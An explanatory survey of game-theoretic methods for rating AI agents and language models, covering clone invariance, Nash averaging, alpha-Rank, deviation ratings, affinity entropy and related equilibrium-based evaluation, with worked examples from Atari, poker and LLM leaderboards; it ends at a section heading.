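The tasks in real collections overlap a lot. *BenchScope* (2026) analyses Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which scored 4,576 language models on six benchmarks, and estimates that the six scores carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Agents overlap too. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can easily crowd a leaderboard by releasing several minor variants of one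 model.

### The case for ignoring copies

A rating method is clone-invariant if adding a copy of an agent or task gives the copy the same rating as the original and leaves every other rating unchanged. The economist Nicolaus Tideman studied the equivalent condition for elections in 1987, where the concern was that similar candidates split the vote. The argument for requiring it in evaluation goes roughly as follows:

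1. Collections of agents and tasks contain many duplicates, and how many there are of each is largely an accident.
2. A duplicate provides no new evidence about how good any agent is, since the original already predicts all of its results.
3. Ratings should change only in response to new evidence about how good the agents are.
4. Ratings should therefore stay the same when somebody adds a duplicate.

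Averages and Elo ratings fail this requirement. The second premise is the most disputable, because the number of copies may be evidence of which tasks or opponents matter.

Balduzzi and colleagues argue that removing duplicates by hand before averaging doesn't scale, and that the bias from a duplicate often shows up only after the results are in. Two tasks can look different and still test the same skill. With a clone-invariant method, evaluators can include every agent and task they have, and the only drawback is the extra computation.

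*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds two practical reasons why duplicates should not affect ratings. First, on a leaderboard where anyone can submit prompts, a developer could inflate a model's score by submitting many versions of a prompt that the model handles well. Second, developers train models to climb leaderboards, so they pass any bias in the ratings on to the models.

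*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) simulates this second effect. Each artificial model has a level of ability in each of several skills, and the prompts test those skills in different proportions. At each step, a new model joins if it gets the highest rating so far. With Elo ratings, the models increasingly specialise in whichever skill the initial prompts happened to test most, whereas with a clone-invariant rating they keep improving across skills. Specialising counts as a failure in this simulation, which is fair only if users need all the skills.

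### How Nash averaging works

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which also rates an agent by its average result but weights the opponents unequally, with weights from a Nash equilibrium. The method has four steps for agents that play each other.

The first step converts each win rate into the rating gap aᵢⱼ it implies, as in the Hodge decomposition. The gaps here are log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), so an even match gives 0 and a 99% win rate gives 4.6. One unit is about 174 Elo points.

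The second step treats the table as a game between two evaluators. Each evaluator picks a team, which is a probability distribution over the agents. If the first picks p and the second picks q, the first receives

Σᵢⱼ pᵢ aᵢⱼ qⱼ

and the second receives the negative of that. The payoff is the average log-odds that an agent drawn from the first team beats an agent drawn from the second.

The third step finds an equilibrium of this game, which is a team p\* that no agent beats on average:

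Σᵢ p\*ᵢ aᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every agent j

There may be several such teams. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which spreads its weight most evenly. They prove that exactly one team has the highest entropy.

The last step rates each agent by its average log-odds against that team:

nᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ p\*ⱼ

No rating can be above zero, because an agent with a positive rating would beat a team that no agent beats. Every agent with positive weight in the team is rated exactly zero, so they all tie for first place.

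In the opening example, A beats both B and C, so the equilibrium puts all its weight on A. Converted to Elo points, the ratings are 0 for A, −35 for B and −382 for C. Adding copies of B doesn't change these ratings because the copies get no weight. But the ratings don't predict results the way Elo ratings do. In Elo, the 347-point gap between B and C would mean that B beats C 88% of the time, whereas B actually wins 52%.

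The same happens with the three players that Elo misranked, where player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Nash averaging correctly ranks player 1 first. It also gives players 2 and 3 the same rating of −35, because it compares them only by their results against player 1.

### A cycle with a duplicate

Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate invariance with a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all with log-odds of 4.6. The equilibrium gives each agent a weight of 1/3, and every rating is zero. They then add a copy of C:

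| | against A | against B | against C₁ | against C₂ | Plain average | Equilibrium weight | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −1.15 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | +1.15 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C₁ | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| C₂ | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

The plain average now favours B because its wins over C count twice. In the equilibrium, the two copies of C evenly split the weight of 1/3 that C had alone. Any other split would also be an equilibrium, but the even one has the highest entropy. B's rating is −4.6 × 1/3 + 4.6 × 1/6 + 4.6 × 1/6 = 0, as before.

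### The theorem and its weak points

Balduzzi and colleagues prove three things about the method. The first is clone invariance. The second is a limited form of continuity: if no entry in the table changes by more than ε, no opponent gains more than ε against the old equilibrium team. The third covers two extreme cases. If the log-odds in every row add up to zero, as in a pure cycle, all agents get equal weight and equal ratings. If the log-odds are exactly the differences between agents' ratings, as Elo assumes, the highest-rated agent gets all the weight, or shares it equally with any agents tied for the top.

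The proof of clone invariance has a gap when there is more than one equilibrium. It shows that each equilibrium of the original table corresponds to equilibria of the table with the copy, but not that the highest-entropy equilibria of the two tables correspond, and they may not. Suppose A and B are exactly even, and D loses to A by 1 and to B by 3. Any mixture of A and B is an equilibrium. The highest-entropy one gives each a half, so D's rating is −2. If we add a copy of B, the highest-entropy mixture gives a third each to A, B and the copy, and D's rating falls to about −2.3.

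Exact ties like this are rare in tables of measured win rates, so the gap matters more in theory than in practice. It can also be fixed. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness of ordinary entropy in a three-player version of the problem and replaced entropy with a measure that counts identical strategies as one.

The weak form of continuity is a more serious limitation. The old team remains hard to beat after a small change in the data, but the equilibrium itself can jump to a different team and take the ratings with it. Balduzzi and colleagues show this by mixing a cycle with a clear ranking and gradually increasing the share of the ranking. At the critical point, the numbers look like this:

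| A's win rate against C | Weights on A, B and C | Rating of A | Rating of B | Rating of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.5% | 0.497, 0.007, 0.497 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50.5% | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | −1.51 | −0.02 |

B loses to A about 82% of the time and beats C about 82% of the time, both before and after the jump. Yet a one-point change in a pairing that doesn't involve B drops it from a tie for first place to last, the equivalent of 262 Elo points. Even after 1,000 games between A and C, the standard error of the win rate is about 1.6 points, so chance could easily determine which set of ratings an evaluator publishes.

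Changing the mix of judges can have the same effect. Khalaf and colleagues study a close relative of Nash averaging that comes from voting theory and uses win margins instead of log-odds. In their example, English speakers prefer model 1 to both its rivals, and Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle. Models 1 and 3 share nearly all the weight when English speakers are just under half of the judges, but model 1 gets all of it when they are just over half. Khalaf and colleagues suggest choosing the team with the best guaranteed result across a range of plausible tables, so that the answer depends less on one exact mixture of judges.

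Another remedy is to penalise uneven teams. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to the game that makes the equilibrium unique and keeps it from jumping. The stronger the penalty, the less the weights can move when the table changes. But the usual penalty, which depends on the sum of the squared weights, breaks clone invariance. The penalty falls when a team divides its weight among copies, so copies attract extra weight. With a very strong penalty, all agents get nearly equal weights, and the method becomes nearly the same as plain averaging. Balduzzi and colleagues faced the same trade-off, because the more stable version of the equilibrium they considered wasn't invariant either.

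### Tasks as opponents and the Atari reanalysis

For a table of agents' scores on tasks, one player picks a distribution over agents to maximize the expected score, and the other picks a distribution over tasks to minimize it. An agent's rating is its average score over the equilibrium distribution of tasks.

For X, Y and Z, the equilibrium puts about 70% of the weight on task 1, 30% on task 3 and none on task 2. X and Z tie at 85.06, and Y scores 85.00. Adding the variant of task 3 changes none of these ratings, though it reversed the order of the plain averages.

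In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues applied this version to the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari video games that was then a standard test for reinforcement learning. They took published scores for 20 agents on 54 games. The agents included Rainbow and several other descendants of DQN, an early deep-learning system for Atari, as well as human players and a program that chose its actions at random. Because the games award points on very different scales, they rescaled each game's scores to run from 0 to 1.

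Human players tied for first place with the best programs. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the programs had seemed better than people only because the collection contained too many games that suited programs and too few that tested distinctively human skills.

A tie at the top is weak evidence that human players were as good overall as the programs they tied with, since every agent in an equilibrium team ties by construction. The result shows only that human players were the best choice for some games that the programs found hard. The researchers also used whichever equilibrium their solver found, which was not necessarily the one with the highest entropy.

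Human players no longer share first place when later programs are included. Marris and colleagues collected newer results, including those of Agent57 and MuZero, which are much stronger than the programs of 2018. Human players rank 18th of 20 by plain average and seventh under a newer clone-invariant method, which also handles games beyond the two-player zero-sum case. They still do relatively well on games that programs find difficult.

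### Most of the tasks get no weight

The most common objection is that the equilibrium discards most of the data. Lanctot and colleagues ran Nash averaging on eight Atari programs and 54 games. Four programs tied for first, and only four games had any weight: Assault, Boxing, Breakout and Venture. A3C tied with Rainbow, even though Rainbow beats every other program on a majority of the games.

They found the same thing with AgentBench, which tests language models as agents on eight tasks such as using databases and browsing the web. GPT-4 was the best of 25 models on every task except web shopping. The equilibrium put 86.5% of its weight on web shopping and the rest on a household task, and GPT-4 tied with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

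An equilibrium of this kind of game uses as many tasks as agents unless some scores coincide exactly, which is why four games went with four tied programs and two tasks with two tied models. With eight programs, it can use at most eight games, no matter how many are available. So although Nash averaging lets evaluators include every task they have, most of the tasks may have no effect on the ratings.

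The emphasis on hard tasks can also make the ratings meaningless. If every agent scores zero on some task, and zero is the lowest score in the table, the task player can put all its weight on that task, and every agent gets the same rating. Rescaling the scores on each task to run from 0 to 1 avoids this extreme case, because the best agent on each task then scores 1.

Nash averaging also fails as a cautious measure of how an agent does when somebody else chooses the tasks. On the original three tasks, Y never scores below 85, whereas X drops to 76 and Z to 74. Y is therefore the safest single choice, but Nash averaging ranks it last. The method's guarantee applies to X and Z as a team, so it is useful only to someone who can switch between them at random.

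Marris and colleagues, who are among the strongest defenders of clone invariance, agree that rating agents on the hardest tasks is "unsatisfying", but they attribute this to the task player's goal, not to invariance itself. They reward the task player for finding tasks that separate the agents, so a task that every agent fails is as useless as one that every agent passes. Liu and colleagues likewise argue that evaluators can express what they want to measure through the players' payoffs. Changing the payoffs in this way answers the objection to hard tasks, but the game is then no longer zero-sum, and finding a unique and invariant equilibrium takes more work.

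### Comparable scores and the choice of agents

Nash averaging adds up scores from different tasks, so the scores have to be on a common scale. Lanctot and colleagues note that with raw Atari scores, all the weight would go to the game Skiing, where scores are below −10,000. Rescaling each game from 0 to 1 solves that problem but assumes that the distance between the worst and best agent means the same in every game. A ranking that uses only the order of the agents on each task avoids this assumption but ignores how large the differences are.

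The ratings can also change a lot when new agents enter. Lanctot and colleagues added human players and a random program to their eight Atari programs. Human players replaced one of the four tied programs, and the four games with positive weight became Montezuma's Revenge, Breakout, Gopher and Asterix, of which only Breakout had been among the original four.

Some of this sensitivity is intentional. Human players aren't a copy of any program, and an agent with new strengths should affect which tasks matter. Adding a weak agent like the random program isn't supposed to matter, but it may have had an effect because a new lowest score changes how a game's scores are rescaled. Lanctot and colleagues added the human players and the random program together, so their test can't separate the two effects. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the weights depend on the agents in the table and recommend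 using the method with a diverse set of agents and tasks.

### When repetition is information

The remaining objection is to the second premise, that a duplicate provides no new evidence. If most of a company's customers want help with spreadsheets, a test set made from their requests will contain many similar spreadsheet tasks. The repetition shows what the customers need, and a clone-invariant rating discards that information. Likewise, a rock-paper-scissors player who will face nine opponents who play rock and one who plays scissors should prefer paper, even though the nine are duplicates.

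Lanctot and colleagues want the ranking to stay the same when a near-copy of an agent is added, but they also want evaluators to be able to give a task more weight by including it more often. Some voting rules achieve both when each task counts as a voter.

Liu and colleagues reply that protecting only one side isn't enough when anyone can submit tasks. They tested this with 17 language models and 500 prompts, using Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge the answers. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro itself did badly. Its Elo rank had dropped sharply after 250 copies, but it stayed first under their three-player equilibrium ratings even after 500 copies. The judge may have favoured its own answers, so the ranking is doubtful, but the comparison still shows how much the copies affected each method. The guarantee covers only exact copies, and the ratings did shift gradually when near-copies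 were added.

Whether duplicate tasks should count depends on where they come from. When the number of similar tasks reflects recorded use, it is good evidence of what people need, and an average over those tasks estimates how well an agent will serve them. But the number is weak evidence of what other users need when anyone can submit the same prompt a hundred times. Nash averaging treats both cases alike, and Balduzzi and colleagues concede that this takes control away from evaluators who may have good reasons to prefer other weights.

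## Ratings for games with many players and mixed motives

Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games, and many games used to test agents don't fit that description. Werewolf has more than two players, and in a bargaining game both sides can gain. An evaluator could still try to rate agents against a Nash equilibrium, since every game with a finite number of players and strategies has one. But such a game may have several equilibria, and which agents rate well may depend on which one the evaluator uses. Finding even one can also take an impractical amount of computation.

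### Too many equilibria

"Bach or Stravinsky" has three equilibria. The two players can both choose Bach, both choose Stravinsky, or each choose their own favourite 60% of the time. Suppose an evaluator rates the strategies of the first player, who prefers Bach, by their average payoff against the second player's equilibrium strategy:

| Equilibrium | Rating of Bach | Rating of Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
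| Both choose Bach | 3 | 0 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 0 | 2 |
| Each chooses their favourite 60% of the time | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Whether Bach is better than, worse than or as good as Stravinsky depends on the equilibrium. Choosing among equilibria is called equilibrium selection. It matters much less in two-player zero-sum games, where every equilibrium gives a player the same payoff and a player can safely take a strategy from any of them. In the concert game, however, both players get nothing if one follows the Bach equilibrium and the other follows the Stravinsky equilibrium. Liu and colleagues use the example of driving, where everyone keeping left is an equilibrium and so is everyone keeping right. Nobody can rate a driver who keeps left without knowing what the other drivers do.

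The other difficulty is computing an equilibrium. Standard software does this quickly for two-player zero-sum games. For games in general, the problem is PPAD-complete, so a fast method for it would also quickly solve a large class of other problems that computer scientists believe are hard.

Omidshafiei and colleagues raise the more basic objection that an equilibrium may describe a state that no actual learning process reaches. When agents keep adapting to each other, their strategies often never settle at an equilibrium. They can cycle instead, and in some two-player games with only three strategies per player, they change chaotically.

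### α-Rank: which agents last

Omidshafiei and colleagues therefore ask which agents persist when all players keep changing the agents they use. Their method, α-Rank, uses a model from evolutionary biology. Each seat in the game has its own population of m individuals. At the start, everyone in a population uses the same agent, so the state of the system is a line-up of one agent per seat.

Now one individual in one population switches to a different agent. This individual is the mutant. From time to time two members of the population compare their payoffs, and one may copy the other. If their payoffs are f and g, the first copies the second with probability

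1 / (1 + e^(α(f − g)))

so people usually copy whoever is doing better, but not always. Mutations are so rare that each mutant agent either takes over its population or dies out before the next one appears. The probability that it takes over, called the fixation probability, is

ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ))

where Δ is the mutant's payoff minus the payoff of the agent it would replace. If the two payoffs are equal, ρ is 1/m.

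Suppose the mutant earns 1 point more, α is 0.1 and the population has 50 members. The top of the fraction is 1 − e^(−0.1) = 0.095 and the bottom is 1 − e^(−5) = 0.993, so the mutant takes over with a probability of about 0.096. The probability is 0.02 for a mutant that earns the same and about 0.0007 for one that earns a point less. Even the better agent usually dies out, because it starts with a single user and copying is noisy.

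These probabilities define a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each step picks at random one of the ways a single seat could change its agent, and the switch succeeds with probability ρ. In the concert game there are always two possible switches, one for each player. When each player goes alone to their own favourite concert, either one gains 2 points by joining the other. With the same α and m, each switch has a fixation probability of 0.18, so the line-up changes at 18% of steps. When both players choose Bach, either one loses by switching, and the line-up changes about once in 200,000 steps.

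The last stage computes the long-run share of time the process spends in each line-up, which is the chain's stationary distribution. These shares are the α-Rank scores. In the concert game, the line-up where both players choose Bach and the one where both choose Stravinsky each score almost exactly a half. The stationary distribution is always unique because every mutant has a nonzero chance of taking over, so the process can get from any line-up to any other. This uniqueness removes the need to select an equilibrium.

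### What α does

The parameter α sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. At zero, payoffs don't matter and every agent gets the same share. As α grows, mutants that earn less almost never take over. In the limit, the process moves only to line-ups where the player who switched does at least as well as before. It ends up in a group of line-ups it can't leave, which Omidshafiei and colleagues call a Markov-Conley chain. The concert game has two of these chains, each with a single line-up, and without noise the starting point would determine which one the process reaches. The researchers therefore recommend a large but finite α, which an evaluator finds by raising α until the ranking stops changing.

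The choice of α can matter a lot, as in a version of rock-paper-scissors where rock beats scissors by 1 point, paper beats rock by 0.5 and scissors beats paper by only 0.1. The Nash equilibrium plays rock 1/16 of the time, paper 5/8 and scissors 5/16. When both players choose from the same strategies, as they do here, α-Rank uses a single population, and Δ is the difference between the two sides' payoffs when the mutant meets the existing agent. With α at 1 and 50 individuals, the population spends about 67% of its time on paper, because scissors has only a small advantage over it. With a very large α, any advantage is enough for a mutant to replace the existing agent, and the population spends exactly a third of its time on each move.

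### Chess, poker and the meaning of time

Omidshafiei and colleagues applied the method to 56 snapshots of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program, from different stages of its chess training. The final snapshot came first with a score of 0.39, ahead of one taken 93.9% of the way through training, which scored 0.22. More training didn't always help, as a snapshot from 86.4% of the way through came fifth, above at least three later ones. The results broadly matched those of Nash averaging, which also favoured the latest snapshots.

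The researchers tested the method on poker games that Nash averaging can't handle. They built payoff tables for three-player and four-player Kuhn poker, a tiny version in which each player gets one card. Each seat had four strategies from successive rounds of a learning procedure, giving 64 line-ups with three players and 256 with four. In both games, the line-up of the most recent strategies ranked in the top five. In Leduc poker, which has about 50 times as many distinct decision situations as two-player Kuhn poker, the method gave all of the weight to the line-up of the earliest strategy on each side.

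At worst, the computation time grows with the cube of the number of line-ups. That is much better than for Nash equilibria, but each added seat multiplies the number of line-ups. Six seats with four possible agents each give 4,096 line-ups, and each line-up requires a payoff estimate.

Time spent in a line-up measures how well the line-up resists replacement by a single change of agent, not how much its members earn. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, α-Rank gives all the weight to mutual defection, although both players would earn more by cooperating. With a large α, α-Rank also does not account for the size of a win, so an agent that loses narrowly to a rival gets no more credit than one that loses heavily. The scores may also leave most agents unranked. Among seven versions of AlphaGo, the full version received all the weight and the other six tied at zero.

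α-Rank can't represent a stable mixture of styles within a population, because in its model of evolution everyone in a population uses the same agent except during brief takeovers.

Marris and colleagues point out that α-Rank isn't clone-invariant either. In rock-paper-scissors with a large α, for example, each move has a one-third share. If we add a copy of scissors, two of the three possible mutants now beat paper, so paper disappears twice as fast. Paper's share falls to 20%, each of the two copies of scissors gets 20%, and rock's share rises to 40%, which puts rock first.

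### Coarse correlated equilibrium and deviation ratings

Marris and colleagues keep the idea of an equilibrium but replace Nash's version with one that is easier to compute. In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise separately. A coarse correlated equilibrium allows them to coordinate, for example by following a shared coin toss. Formally, it is a probability distribution σ over line-ups such that no player p would gain on average by committing in advance to any fixed strategy a′:

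δₚ(a′) = Σₐ σ(a) [uₚ(a′, a₋ₚ) − uₚ(a)] ≤ 0

Here uₚ(a) is what player p gets in line-up a, and uₚ(a′, a₋ₚ) is what p would get by playing a′ while the others stay as they are. The sum δₚ(a′) is the deviation gain of a′.

In the concert game, the players can toss a fair coin to decide whether both go to Bach or both go to Stravinsky. The first player then gets 3 for Bach and 2 for Stravinsky, an average of 2.5. If the first player committed to Bach before the toss while the other still followed the coin, the first player would get 3 half the time and 0 otherwise. That averages 1.5, so the deviation gain is −1. Committing to Stravinsky would give the first player an average of 1, so the deviation gain is −1.5.

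A game usually has many coarse correlated equilibria too. But the conditions that define them are linear in σ, so linear programming, a standard and fast method of optimisation, can search through all of them. The deviation rating of a strategy is its deviation gain in the strictest equilibrium, meaning the one that makes committing in advance as costly as possible. The procedure has three steps:

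1. Find the distribution σ that makes the largest deviation gain, over all strategies of all players, as small as possible.
2. Give that value as a rating to the strategies whose gains prevent it from going any lower, and hold their gains fixed from then on.
3. Repeat with the remaining strategies until every strategy has a rating.

In the concert game, the first round finds the fair coin. The largest gain is −1, for each player's own favourite. With a biased coin, one player would lose less by insisting on their favourite. The second round gives −1.5 to each player's other option. Both players' favourites therefore rate higher, and this single answer replaces the three conflicting ones from the Nash equilibria.

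Several distributions may produce the same deviation gains, but they all give the same ratings, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose between them. Marris and colleagues prove that the ratings always exist, are unique and are never above zero, and that a strategy that is at least as good as another in every situation never gets a lower rating. In two-player zero-sum games, the ratings match those from Nash averaging, up to a constant.

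The ratings are also clone-invariant because a copy has the same deviation gain as the original. Repeating a number in a list doesn't change the maximum, though it would change the average.

### A biased game and a simulated race

Marris and colleagues illustrate the ratings with the game theorist Lloyd Shapley's variant of rock-paper-scissors, in which both players lose 8 points if they choose the same move. In their version, rock beats scissors by 4 points, paper beats rock by 2 and scissors beats paper by 1. They add a fourth strategy that plays the Nash equilibrium mixture, which is about 36% rock, 41% paper and 22% scissors.

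| Strategy | Average payoff against all four | Deviation rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | −2.21 | −2.82 |
| Paper | −2.46 | −2.82 |
| Nash mixture | −2.59 | −2.82 |
| Scissors | −3.46 | −2.82 |

Rock has the best average because it beats scissors by a large margin, but that average treats scissors as being as common as every other strategy. The researchers then filled the population with mixed strategies close to paper. Scissors now had the best average, while the deviation ratings stayed tied. Only removing most of the scissors players broke the cycle and put paper ahead.

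They also simulated a race to improve agents, starting with eight random strategies for each player. In each round, they rated the strategies and replaced the bottom quarter with new random ones. They measured progress by how far the surviving population was from a coarse correlated equilibrium of the full game, not just of the payoff table. In three-player Kuhn poker, selecting by average payoff and selecting by deviation rating both reduced the distance. In Sheriff, a bargaining game with bribes, only selecting by deviation rating did.

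This is useful evidence that the ratings capture information that averages miss, but the test is biased towards them because it measures success as closeness to the same kind of equilibrium that defines the ratings. The agents' average payoffs were no better than under the simpler method. It is still unknown whether real developers would build better agents by following these ratings.

### Two models and a prompt

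Liu and colleagues apply equilibrium ratings to language models by treating evaluation as a game with three players. The king picks a model, the rebel picks a model to challenge it, and the third player picks the prompt that both models answer. A judge compares the answers and gives the king a payoff between −1 and 1. The third player gets the absolute value of that payoff, so it does best by picking prompts that separate the two models.

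The rebel gets the negative of the king's payoff unless both pick the same model, in which case the rebel gets −1. Without this rule, both could settle on the same strong model. Their answers would then never differ in quality, so the prompt player would have no reason to prefer one prompt over another.

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models that were current in mid-2024 on 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, whose makers selected prompts to separate strong models. The models included the May 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all long since superseded. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged every pair of models on every prompt eight times, four times in each order.

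The resulting game has at least 80 Nash equilibria in which no player randomises. The king is Gemini 1.5 Pro in some, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in others, and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash in others still. One such equilibrium arises whenever a model beats all the others by the maximum margin on a single prompt, because no player can then gain by changing its choice. A rating based on whichever equilibrium the software found first would be close to arbitrary.

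Liu and colleagues select one equilibrium by starting with players who choose completely at random, then gradually making them more sensitive to payoffs and following the equilibrium as it moves. They also computed 127 other equilibria with mixed strategies and checked what would happen if the players failed to coordinate on the same one. The selected equilibrium was the least risky of all 128.

### Affinity entropy

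This procedure starts by weighting all strategies equally, so adding clones of a strategy can change the result. If the strategies are A and B, each starts with half the weight. If there are nine copies of B, they start with nine tenths of the weight between them, and the procedure may reach a different equilibrium.

Choosing the equilibrium with the highest ordinary entropy fails for a similar reason, as Liu and colleagues show with the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 1. If neither does, both lose 12. The equilibrium with the highest entropy is symmetric, with each driver swerving with probability 11/12. In two others, one driver always swerves and the other always goes straight. But if both drivers get a second copy of "straight", the driver who always goes straight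 can choose evenly between the copies. This raises that equilibrium's entropy just above that of the symmetric one, so the rule selects a different outcome even though the copies add nothing new to the game.

Their solution is affinity entropy, which takes into account how similar the strategies are. They compare the payoffs of every pair of strategies and give the pair a similarity from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the two are identical. Let K be the table of these similarities, and let U be the same table with each column rescaled to length 1. In the version they use, the affinity entropy of a mixture x is

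H(x) = 1 − Σᵢ (Ux)ᵢ²

Suppose there are three strategies, A, B and an exact copy of B, with weights a, b and b′, and that A is nothing like B. The formula simplifies to 1 − a² − (b + b′)². This value is largest when A has half the weight and the two copies share the other half in any proportion, so A gets the same weight as if there were only one B. Maximizing ordinary entropy would give the two copies a combined weight of two thirds.

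Liu and colleagues used affinity entropy in the test where Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed first despite hundreds of added copies of prompts it handled badly. When they repeated the test with ordinary entropy, the equilibrium ratings changed, so protecting ratings against copies requires affinity entropy as well as an equilibrium. Without the added prompts, most models ranked within one or two places of their Elo position.

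### Ties at the top

Equilibrium ratings often put several agents in joint first place. Marris and colleagues applied deviation ratings to August 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first. In Liu and colleagues' test, a version of their method based on coarse correlated equilibrium produced a three-way tie between Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, but the version based on Nash equilibrium separated them.

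Marris and colleagues consider such ties reasonable. Each of the four LiveBench leaders was particularly good at something, such as writing code or summarising, and no data can establish which ability matters more to a particular user. On this view, a strict ranking would only hide an arbitrary choice about how to weight these abilities.

That defence is fair when the strengths are comparable, but models can also get equal ratings when they aren't. Suppose there are only two models and two tasks, and X beats Y by 20 points on one task but loses by 1 point on the other. Under deviation ratings, with the task player rewarded for separating the models, both models get a rating of about −0.62. The equilibrium puts 95% of its weight on the line-up in which both sides choose Y and the task is the one that Y narrowly wins. The task player gains nothing by switching to the other task, since two copies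 of Y score the same on every task. The models would tie with any other margins, as long as each is better at one task, so the ratings hide the 20-point difference that most people choosing between these models would want to know about.

### Who decides what a prompt should want?

Unlike a model or a poker player, a prompt has no obvious aim, so the evaluator has to invent its payoff, and the choice affects the results. Marris and colleagues rated 20 Atari agents in two ways. When the task player was rewarded for making agents score badly, four agents tied for first. When it was rewarded for separating two competing agents, three tied for first: Agent57, MuZero and a version of an earlier program called R2D2. Each of the three was far better than most of its rivals on at least one game that was difficult for nearly all agents, as Agent57 was on Pitfall.

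A prompt player rewarded for separating models benefits as much from spurious differences as from real ones. Models can give different answers because a prompt is ambiguous, or get different scores because the judge is biased or the answer key is wrong. Liu and colleagues found that a small set of prompts that separate the leading models largely determines the ratings, so a few bad prompts in that set could badly distort the ratings. Having people check the prompts with the most weight before publishing a ranking would be worthwhile.

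NashEval, which Ma and colleagues introduced in September 2026, produces separate results for each context, such as a type of prompt, a language or a group of users. This avoids having to invent an aim for the prompt. For each context, the method sets up a two-player zero-sum game between models, where the payoffs are the margins by which people prefer one model to another. The models with positive weight in the equilibrium are the winners for that context. Developers can use these sets of winners directly to send each prompt to a suitable model, without needing a single best model.

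Each user compares only a few models, so most of the payoff table for any one context is missing. NashEval first trains a model to predict the missing comparisons, then corrects the predictions using the comparisons that people did make. Suppose it predicts that users prefer one model by an average margin of 0.20 on a certain type of prompt, and that 10% of those prompts have a real comparison, with an average margin of 0.05. Each real comparison then stands for ten prompts, and the correction lowers the estimate to 0.05. NashEval also trains a second model to predict the equilibrium directly from the context, which avoids solving a new game for every prompt.

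Ma and colleagues prove that small errors in the predictions have a much smaller effect on the final result. They assume that every relevant comparison has some chance of appearing, and that whether it appears doesn't depend on its outcome once the context is known. Public leaderboards could easily violate the second assumption, for instance if people vote only when one answer is clearly better.

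### Equilibria from rankings alone

All of these methods except α-Rank with a very large α depend on the sizes of payoffs, which may mean little when the payoffs come only from a judge's scores or from points in different video games. In *Nash without Numbers*, Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues (2026) define an equilibrium that needs only rankings. In what they call a context-ordinal game, each player can rank its own actions for any given choice of actions by the others, but not say how much it prefers one to another.

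A best response to an opponent who randomises is hard to define when there are no payoffs to average, so Gemp and colleagues use a vote. Suppose an opponent plays rock 25% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 45%. Against rock, a player prefers paper, then rock, then scissors, and this ranking gets 25% of the votes. The rankings against paper and scissors get 30% and 45%. One possible voting rule gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second. Rock then scores 1.15, scissors 1.05 and paper 0.80, so rock is the best response. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player and possibly mixed, in which every player uses only actions that win this vote.

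An equilibrium provably exists for several families of voting rules. It is no easier to compute than an ordinary Nash equilibrium, because a two-player zero-sum game can stop being zero-sum once a voting rule replaces the payoffs.

One test of the method used older Atari results and gave each agent one of four grades on each game. Rainbow ranked as the strongest agent even when the other player chose games to make agents do badly. Nash averaging had left it in a four-way tie on similar data. Grading makes the result depend less on how points compare between games, but it doesn't distinguish a narrow lead from a huge one within the same grade.

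### Are real co-players anywhere near equilibrium?

An agent's rating at equilibrium is relevant only if its co-players will play roughly according to that equilibrium. Gemp and colleagues provide some evidence on whether people do, from 115 online elections in which groups of four chose a leader. Each participant stated how willing they were to lead, ranked the others as candidates, and separately reported whom they really wanted. Only about 30% of the elections were in equilibrium. In the rest, at least one person could have got a result they preferred by voting differently or changing their stated willingness to lead.

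A 30% rate of equilibrium play is less damaging than it looks, because a single mistake is enough to put a group of four out of equilibrium. If people made mistakes independently, that rate would mean that about three in four individuals chose as well as they could. The participants also had to vote without knowing how the others would. Still, an evaluator who assumed equilibrium play would have been wrong about most of these groups.

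*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) proposes directly measuring how far a language model's play is from equilibrium in games with hidden information. It compares the model's action probabilities at each decision with those of a computed equilibrium that is almost impossible to exploit. It also asks the model for its beliefs about the hidden information and checks whether its action is the best one given those beliefs. This helps separate models with inaccurate beliefs from models that have accurate beliefs but choose poor actions.

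Five of the eight properties that *Instrumenting Failure* tests depend on which equilibrium is used for comparison, so equilibrium selection is a problem here as well. Even two-player Kuhn poker has a range of equilibria, which differ in how often the first player bets with the highest card. A model could play one of these equilibria perfectly and still be far from the reference strategy.

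## Ranking agents by votes instead of scores

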